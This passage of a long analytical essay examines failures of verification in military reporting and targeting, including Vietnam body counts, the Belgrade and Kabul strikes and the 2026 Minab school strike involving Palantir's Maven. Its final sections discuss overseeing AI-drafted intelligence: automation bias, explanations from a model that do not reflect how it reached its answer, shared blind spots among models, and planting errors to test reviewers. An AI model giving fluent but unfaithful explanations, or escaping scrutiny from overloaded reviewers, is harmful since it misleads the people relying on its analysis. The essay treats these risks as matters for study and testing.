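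Wong and Gerras didn't choose their officers at random or count how many admitted lying, so they can't show how common lying was. But officers had little to gain from such admissions, and the evidence for the shortage of training days doesn't depend on what they said.

### Counting the dead and grading hamlets

Inaccurate reporting was also a much older problem. In 1970 an Army War College study found it "rampant throughout the Army". The war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so the US command counted enemy dead. Superiors compared units by their body counts, and a high count could help an officer's career. Each unit counted its own kills and could record a dead civilian as a guerrilla. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said that units often inflated the count.

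Headquarters could have compared body counts with the number of weapons captured, which was harder to invent. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Among other reasons for the gap, the division said it killed many guerrillas from the air or at night. The Army's inspector general later estimated that there might have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

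The command also had American advisers grade thousands of hamlets every month, from A for the most secure to E, with V for those under Viet Cong control. An adviser might have dozens of hamlets and couldn't visit them all, so he relied on South Vietnamese officials who wanted good grades. From 1970 advisers instead answered questions that were more factual, and a computer calculated the grade. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, but the information still came from the same advisers and officials.

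### More reports or more visits

After a failure, headquarters can easily demand another report, because the work falls on somebody else. Wong and Gerras recommend fewer requirements, and sampling or audits instead of an officer's signature on minor matters. Suppose one unit in five falsely reports that it has finished its training. Collecting more of the same reports won't reveal this. If inspectors make surprise visits to ten units chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one false report is

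1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

In 2025 the U.S. Army cut its mandatory training tasks from 24 to 17, according to its *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness*. The following year it began requiring an online cybersecurity course every five years instead of annually. DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026) reported that the Army had found no better results from annual training than from less burdensome methods. But Task & Purpose reported that no Army office was assigned to track the effects of the 2025 cuts, and that an official expected to manage them through "commanders having conversations". A few surprise tests would show whether soldiers still knew what the courses had taught.

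Sampling isn't enough when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Visits to ten random flights would almost certainly have missed the one from Minot, so somebody has to look inside every missile. Inspectors can then watch crews do this check. The Defense Science Board found that nuclear inspections had become too narrow to notice that crews had changed the procedure, and sometimes tested a unit's ability to prepare only one aircraft. The board asked for much broader inspections, and about three years later, Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*, it recommended fewer of them. The two recommendations are compatible, since a unit can learn more from one thorough inspection than from several narrow ones.

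Fewer reports and more visits are better for routine work, provided that commanders accept honest bad news. Wong and Gerras suggest that commanders aim for full compliance but sometimes settle for a report of 85%. If a captain who reports 85% loses a promotion to one who falsely reports 100%, other captains will notice and may start reporting falsely too, and no commander can visit them all to check.

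## Checking a target before a strike

Most checks on a target have to come before the launch because a strike can't be undone. The commander who approves a strike has usually never seen the target and relies on people who may know it only as an entry in a database.

### The steps and what each assumes

US doctrine for choosing and attacking targets is in a manual called *Joint Targeting*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes its cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, and the staff find and rank targets that would serve them. The staff work out which weapons could do the job, and the commander decides and assigns forces. Crews then plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. For a building that planners choose well in advance, this cycle gives people nine chances to notice a mistake, though the order varies and some steps overlap:

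| Step | What people do | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Propose a building whose loss would hurt the enemy | The report or image that identified it |
| Database entry | Record its location and function | That the nominator identified it correctly |
| Target validation | Confirm that it is still what the entry describes and may lawfully be struck | The entry, if they are in a hurry |
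| No-strike list | Look for schools, hospitals and other protected sites | That somebody recognised each site and listed it |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Predict how many civilians a given weapon would kill | That the target itself has no civilians in it |
| Legal review | Decide whether the attack would be lawful | The facts in the file |
| Approval | Accept or reject the target | That the staff and the lawyer did their checks |
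| Last look | Examine the target again shortly before the strike | The file's description of what they are looking at |
| Damage assessment | Find out what the weapon hit and what it achieved | At first, that the intended target was the right one |

The database entry may be many years old. A former senior defence official said in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building years ahead, under several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike, so one that was accurate when written can be wrong by then.

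Target validation is supposed to catch outdated labels in the target database. Doctrine requires targeting staff to use current information from every type of source and not simply accept the database label. If they accept it anyway, the later steps mostly test whether the plan suits the building described in the file. A military lawyer's analysis of a strike on a naval storehouse, for example, can be well reasoned even though the building is no longer a naval storehouse.

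The estimate of civilian harm shows how far off a careful answer can be. Suppose 30 people live in flats beside a storehouse, and a missile aimed at the storehouse has a 10% chance of killing each of them. The staff would expect

30 × 0.1 = 3 deaths.

Now suppose the storehouse has become a school with 200 pupils, and the missile would kill 60% of them. The expected toll is

3 + 200 × 0.6 = 123 deaths.

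The staff would still report three, because they count the civilians near a military target and assume there are none inside it. The lawyer would then ask whether the storehouse was worth three civilian lives, and the commander would approve the strike on the lawyer's advice.

Either of them can ask the date of the latest satellite image without knowing how to read it. This is like asking a briefer when anyone last saw the suspects in Bangkok.

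### Belgrade and Kabul

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency as a target. It had the right street address, but an officer tried to locate the headquarters from the house numbers on nearby streets and picked the wrong building.

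Military and intelligence staff then reviewed the target and found nothing wrong. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases they used to check targets had its new location, so consulting a second or third added almost nothing. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that July that some American officials had known where the embassy was, but the reviewers had not been looking for an embassy and did not ask them. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

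In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the people choosing the target had fresh evidence and misread it. Three days after a suicide bombing at the airport, they were expecting another attack by Islamic State and had been told to look for a white Toyota Corolla. They watched an aid worker drive one around the city for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for an attack. A missile then killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, according to ProPublica.

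The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss. He proposed putting a red team beside the people directing a strike, which would give someone the job of suggesting innocent explanations, such as that the driver was delivering water. A red team would probably still have approved the target in Belgrade if it had used the same databases.

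### The school beside the naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base.

According to Just Security, workers fenced off the building, took down watchtowers and opened three public entrances between 2013 and 2016. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Bloomberg dated the end of the work to 2017 in a September 2026 investigation, which Torpey (2026) summarised for Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. By either account, the building had been visibly separate for about nine years when the missiles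 hit it. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

Estimates of how many people died vary:

- The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.
- Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press, but 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen of CNN.
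- Michigan Public (2026), carrying an early NPR report, gave at least 165.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gave more than 170.
- B.T.'s *Forældre sørger stadig over dræbte børn efter angreb på iransk skole* (2026), on a visit to the school by the news agency AFP, gave at least 155.
- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gave 156, including 120 children.

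Airwars' count is the most useful because others can check the name of each of the 157 people. The two Iranian figures probably come from the same number, 168, which one outlet treated as the total and the other as the number of children.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Torpey gives two and Just Security three, while the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself. The number matters because, according to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion, and the next missile hit that room. Someone looking at the site between those two strikes might have seen children. But missiles that arrive in quick succession leave very little time to look, and no published finding shows whether anyone tried.

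### One analyst's note

Bloomberg reported in June, according to Torpey, that an analyst in the US system had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database targeting staff used, and the people who prepared the strike never saw them. A Los Angeles Times report, relayed by The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, also identified the missed note and the separate systems as central failures. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier and that word had not spread widely enough.

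The database still had the old description. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied a code that classed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used it to produce coordinates without checking it against current images. Unlike in the Belgrade case, where the correct address was missing from the databases, the government had the correct information here but stored it where nobody planning a strike would look.

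The analyst may have thought that recording the change was enough. Unless someone is responsible for entering such remarks in the targeting database and telling the analyst when this is done, the analyst cannot know whether a remark has led to a correction or will go unread.

### The warnings about old intelligence

In July 2026, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

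A report by 袁 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, gave more of CNN's account. Both an older database, MIDB, and a newer one, MARS, indicated that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so the analysts started with the missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that most directly threatened American forces. The information on many lower-priority targets, including the school, was still old when the war began. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

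Starting with the launchers made sense, because a launcher can move overnight and kill Americans the next day. Buildings don't move, so commanders could have left the unchecked ones for the second or third day. They may have wanted to hit the naval base on the first day, before its crews could disperse, but that doesn't explain why nobody looked at a recent picture of the base first.

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmation. To see how much time was at stake, suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare an old image of a building with a new one. Checking 1,000 buildings would take

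1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours,

or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. If 10 of the 1,000 entries described buildings that civilians had taken over, and the analysts recognised 8 of them, they would prevent 8 strikes like the one on the school. Some comparisons would take much longer than 30 minutes, and Central Command may not have had 50 analysts to spare. Even so, the number of targets on the first day was a choice, and planners had been preparing for longer than a day.

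According to CNN's sources, the warnings applied to much of the list, and nothing in the reports suggests that any of them singled out the school. An officer who sees the same alert on hundreds of targets can't use it to decide which one to look at first. The analyst's note described the right building but reached none of the people who needed it. If the alert had shown each entry's age and whether any other system held a more recent remark, an officer could have sorted the list and started with the buildings most likely to have changed.

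### What the law required

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so in Minab. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack despite awareness of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as Torpey reports.

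When only preliminary findings were public, Just Security had argued that a war crimes case was unlikely to succeed. It considered a different offence, intentionally attacking civilian objects, and argued that someone who believed an old database entry had not committed it. It agreed that using such old data was hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, and suggested that a court martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic. Prosecutors would then have to show only that a particular officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it.

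The two conclusions differ mainly over what the people responsible knew. Just Security wrote that commanders were unlikely to be liable without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the mistake. CNN later reported that commanders had received warnings that the information was unreliable, but not that they were about to hit a school. Those warnings make it much harder to call the strike an honest mistake that nobody could have foreseen, but they don't show that anyone meant to hit a school.

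### The people whose job was to look

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon began hiring people to find such mistakes. It adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and assigned about 200 people to it, according to ProPublica. Some joined regional commands, and about 30 worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. Before a campaign, the staff would map where civilians lived and worked and update the no-strike list. Afterwards, they would investigate reports of civilian deaths and use the lessons in training.

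Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of this work ended after Hegseth became defence secretary. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg reported that fewer than 20 people remained across the whole department. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

Wes Bryant, who led the center's work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped it from updating the no-strike lists. Another former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Bryant lost his job in the cuts and has criticised the administration since, but his account of the center's work matches those of ProPublica's other sources.

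Some of the failures predate the staff cuts. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, three years before the plan existed. Bryant himself said people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The larger staff had up to two years to find the school and apparently didn't. Even a team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in the final days.

The cuts removed a good chance of finding the school during the months of planning before the war. A team asked to map the civilians around a naval base would start with the places where civilians gather, and a school next to the base would be hard to miss. Targeting staff start with the enemy's buildings and decide which to hit, so they have less reason to look up schools.

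Opponents of the programme argued that the laws of war and ordinary targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight might make commanders hesitate. The first argument holds only if the people applying the rules have accurate facts. The second may be true in a fast-moving battle, where a platoon under fire can't wait for an adviser, but it is much weaker for a strike on a building that has stood for decades.

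### What Maven did, and what people expected of it

The staff who put together the first day's targets used the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It shows satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data on one screen, and it can suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can choose an aircraft or ship, order the strike through the program and watch the result. Klare reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran.

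People with knowledge of the campaign disagree about how much this mattered in Minab. In March, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that the people who compiled the target list were at fault (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By their account, Central Command had probably kept the base on a list the United States had built up over decades, and analysts missed both the new walls and public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, because it can take in much more information than people.

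Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this. A reviewer who sees only a recent picture of some buildings beside a naval base has little reason to ask, because the change is visible only next to an older picture.

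In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's own review instead emphasized to Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it isn't clear why. Staff entered the Minab site with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. The officials also blamed bad intelligence and outdated satellite images.

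A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In none of them did Maven create the wrong label. The classification was in US databases for years, and people failed to correct it. Semafor's sources don't rule out that users later expected too much of the program. That would also be a human error, but it would be a reason to change how the military trains people and what the program displays, as well as how analysts maintain the database.

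Everyone quoted also has something to protect. Palantir has contracts to keep, and Central Command officers benefit if a supplier shares the blame. Palantir also employs former senior officers, several of whom have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, so people on both sides have a reason to blame the data instead of each other.

It would help to know what training Maven's users received and what they saw on their screens. If they could see the warnings about old intelligence and clicked past them, the program had worked as they expected. If the warnings stayed in the databases and never appeared in Maven, users could easily have assumed that somebody had already checked a clean-looking recommendation. Just Security was concerned about the second possibility, in which software gives an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". No official has publicly said which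 happened.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies a human reviewer may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the program could have performed a check that some users thought it was performing, but not that Palantir had promised it would. Commanders now need to know how often the new check misses something before they let anyone rely on it.

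The role of Claude, an Anthropic AI model used inside Maven, is also in dispute. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents. The difference matters because a reviewer can check a summary against the original document, whereas a suggested target may come with no explanation. The military itself may be unable to settle such questions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked about earlier strikes, said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular ones had used AI.

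Without such records, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without the software. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thought it mattered less whether a person or a machine made the decision than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

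### The review nobody ordered

US forces usually check the results of a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its intended target and how much damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

Analysts completed the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours. On 7 March President Trump nevertheless told reporters that Iran had done it.

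The third stage had not begun by early July. The DIA was waiting for a specific request, and no one had made one. Cohen's sources called the delay unprecedented for such a prominent strike. In 2025 the DIA had assessed the damage to Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for such a request, which led to the public row with the White House.

The US official who defended relying on a separate investigation said it had to be independent of Central Command and of any agency with a role in the strike. This is a reasonable argument, because the DIA had supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own mistake. The investigator was a general from outside Central Command. But the first version of the findings, submitted in April, went to Central Command, which has held it since, even though the findings cover how the command's own officers approved the target.

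The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many people. The 2019 note and the old database entries support this, but they don't explain why the Pentagon could not publish the basic facts first, as it did after the Kabul strike, when it took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened.

*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. Almost everything known about the American side of the strike therefore comes from officials who would not be named, and the published findings could change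 parts of that account.

By the end of the war's first month, US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets. People noticed the mistake in Minab because the building was full of children whose parents came looking for them. If another old entry led to a strike on an empty clinic or a food warehouse, far fewer people outside Iran would hear of it, and the officers who chose the target might record the strike as a success.

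## When software does part of the analysis

The software that recommended the Minab target relied on a label that people had written. Intelligence agencies are starting to use software that writes assessments itself. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no human took part. It isn't clear what the report was about, or whether anyone checked it before it reached a reader.

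Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The CIA plans to build them into all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Much of the current work is more modest. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, in areas such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

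Ellis said the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But whoever drafts a key judgment chooses the main conclusion and decides how firmly to state it, which is a large part of the thinking. Some of the worst faults in the 2002 estimate on Iraq were in its key judgments.

The CIA has since reorganised its technology offices, partly to make better use of AI (SC Media, 2026, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*). Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it.

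Martin's *AI and expertise* starts from the idea that intelligence is already a form of delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an agency. On that view, AI is another link in the chain, and the checks agencies use on people are a sensible first model for checking its work.

### Which checks carry over

Tracing citations carries over well. Software can open every endnote in a draft and compare the sentence with the source, which few human reviewers have time to do. But AI also makes citation errors of its own. A review of research on open-source intelligence, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), cites one system whose citations were 96% accurate. If each citation in a paper with 50 of them independently has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

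0.96^50 ≈ 0.13.

An accurate citation can still point to a false report, as it would have with Curveball. Software could help more by counting how many separate people supplied the information cited in a paper's endnotes, and by finding every paper that used a source whose reporting later proved false. In 2005, the US agencies had no system for finding those papers.

IARPA, the agencies' research arm, had Curveball in mind when it launched a programme called REASON. According to IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), the software would point analysts to evidence they had overlooked and help them decide which explanation had the most support. IARPA planned almost four years of work, including independent testing, but did not guarantee success. Even if the software works, it can't find doubts that nobody wrote down, such as a warning given over lunch.

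Comparing a draft with the tradecraft standards is also easy to automate. Human raters often disagree about these standards, although *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* argues that training can make raters much more consistent. Software could apply one reading of the standards to every paper, but that reading might be a poor one. If the same software writes the drafts, they will tend to contain whatever it scores highly, such as the right headings.

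The reasoning is harder to check, because a model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. People do this too, like the British analysts whose conclusions didn't match their own matrices. But a reviewer can test a model by removing a source and running the analysis again, which wouldn't work on an analyst. If one informant's reports are described as decisive in the explanation, but the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is wrong. The reviewer should run each version several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance.

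A second answer is worth much less if it comes from the same model. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and a model finds 80 of them. A second copy may share most of its blind spots and miss 16 of the other 20. A human reviewer who finds only 60 errors in 100, but whose oversights are unrelated to the model's, would miss

20 × 0.4 = 8.

The weaker reviewer therefore leaves half as many errors. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several suppliers so that no single company can restrict how the agency uses AI. Using several suppliers could also give it more independent reviewers, but only if it tests whether their mistakes differ.

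### How a model can shape the question

In June 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, by Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University. Pfaff argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data faster. Generative AI also suggests hypotheses, summarises evidence and builds narratives, so before analysts reach a conclusion, it has already influenced how they frame the problem and which options they consider. Unlike a colleague, who can do the same in conversation, a model can do this at every stage of every paper.

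Suppose an analyst asks a model how Norland might attack the port of Vesk. The model describes three routes and cites its sources accurately. A reviewer could check every citation and find no errors, even though nobody has asked whether Norland is bluffing.

Pfaff also worries that analysts will drift towards the most common interpretation, and that junior analysts will learn less if they consult a model instead of a mentor. The article recommends that agencies:

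- mark what AI contributed and record the prompts;
- protect dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques;
- use several models alongside human judgment;
- train analysts in the limits of AI;
- keep audit logs and investigate mistakes that AI contributed to.

The article reports no experiment measuring how strong these effects are. Its claim that AI cannot think is also harder to defend now that models solve important open problems in mathematics (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But Pfaff's main argument doesn't depend on that claim. A more capable model would probably frame questions better on average, and analysts would find it harder to notice when it framed one badly.

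An analyst can write every word of a report and still be answering an AI model's version of the question. Marking which sentences came from AI won't reveal this influence, so the record of prompts is more useful. Analysts could also list their own explanations before they open the tool, just as they should record their own estimates before seeing a colleague's.

### AI forecasts and reports

AI has quickly caught up with skilled human forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems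 were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, although four of them individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an agency can't count on improving a forecast by adding more models.

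These contests differ from intelligence work in ways that matter to a minister. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price, so the result doesn't show that people are better than AI. But an agency with a secret question usually has no market price to start from. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but counts conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Ministers often need conditional forecasts, such as whether Norland would attack if they sent a warship.

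Models have done less well in tests of written reports. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) has models do the work of an analyst who studies computer attacks, and human experts grade the final drafts on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and sourcing. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, models in a three-stage test of this kind could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions about who was behind an attack.

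In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two experts graded AI-written reports on peacebuilding. Reports from a GPT model earned 62% of the possible points for relevance and completeness, and those from a LLaMA model earned 64%. Both did worst on repetition and omissions. The experts preferred the GPT version in 76% of direct comparisons, despite its slightly lower score. A reader who judges a report by how well it reads may not notice what it leaves out. These figures don't compare AI with human authors, and the newest models would probably score higher.

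### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. People with the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, reject systems that are more reliable than they are.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right varied at random. After advice from the AI, the people least familiar with AI switched their answer 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those moderately familiar and 22% for the most familiar. This suggests that a little knowledge makes people more trusting, though switching was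 sometimes the right decision.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

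The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they counted 516 cadet trials, almost as many as the number of easy rounds with any AI advice at all:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524.

Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

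The cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging, and they trusted an adviser more if it had been tested extensively. But they were volunteers judging pictures, and their training may not explain the difference. Officers who have already reviewed dozens of reports that day might do worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, so analysts who care about the result may check more carefully than paid survey participants. However, Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make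 more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a better drafting tool could make its reviewers less careful.

### Rereading everything or signing everything

Supporters of AI can argue that human review has always skipped most of the evidence. A model can reread all of Curveball's reports, compare every old image on a target list with a new one, and repeat both checks the next day. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* adds that finished papers usually omit the alternatives analysts considered and the source biases they weighed. AI tools could record both in a log that accompanies the assessment, so a reviewer could see much more of the work.

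Sceptics doubt that the reviewer would have time to check the work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is that people rely on it too much. Someone who reviews eight reports in an eight-hour day can spend an hour on each. If software raises the number to 80, the reviewer has six minutes for each. That is enough time to read a short report and sign it but not to check the sources in its endnotes, though the file would still show that a human had approved it.

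An agency could fit both descriptions if its software checks sources more thoroughly but its staff check the software less. Much depends on whether managers use the time AI saves to examine each paper more closely or to publish more papers. Ratcliffe's emphasis on speed suggests a real risk that they will publish more.

An agency can't tell from its approval rate whether reviewers are catching serious errors. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 of 100 drafts. She may have rejected the only two with serious errors, but if ten had them, she approved at least eight of those.

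To measure how often reviewers catch errors, an agency could plant known errors in some drafts and remove any missed errors before publication. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, her true rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. The agency could then see whether the rate falls as her workload grows. It should also include sound drafts, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

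The same drafts should also go to the software alone, to people alone, and to people using the software. If people using the software catch no more errors than the software does alone, their sign-off adds nothing to its check. Logs of how long reviewers spend and how many endnotes they open would help explain the results, though reviewers can open a source without reading it.

The agency could test Pfaff's concern in a separate experiment by giving two randomly chosen groups of analysts the same question, letting only one group use AI from the start, and comparing the explanations each group considers. It should also compare the forecasts in its published papers, prepared with and without AI, to what later happened and score them.

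The planted errors should include wrong dates, but also the kinds of error that have caused disasters, such as a missing hypothesis, a dropped caveat or two reports from one informant presented as independent. Testers would have to write new files for this. The prewar files on Iraq would be a poor test, because a model trained on the WMD Commission's report could repeat the report's finding that Curveball was lying without detecting it from the files.
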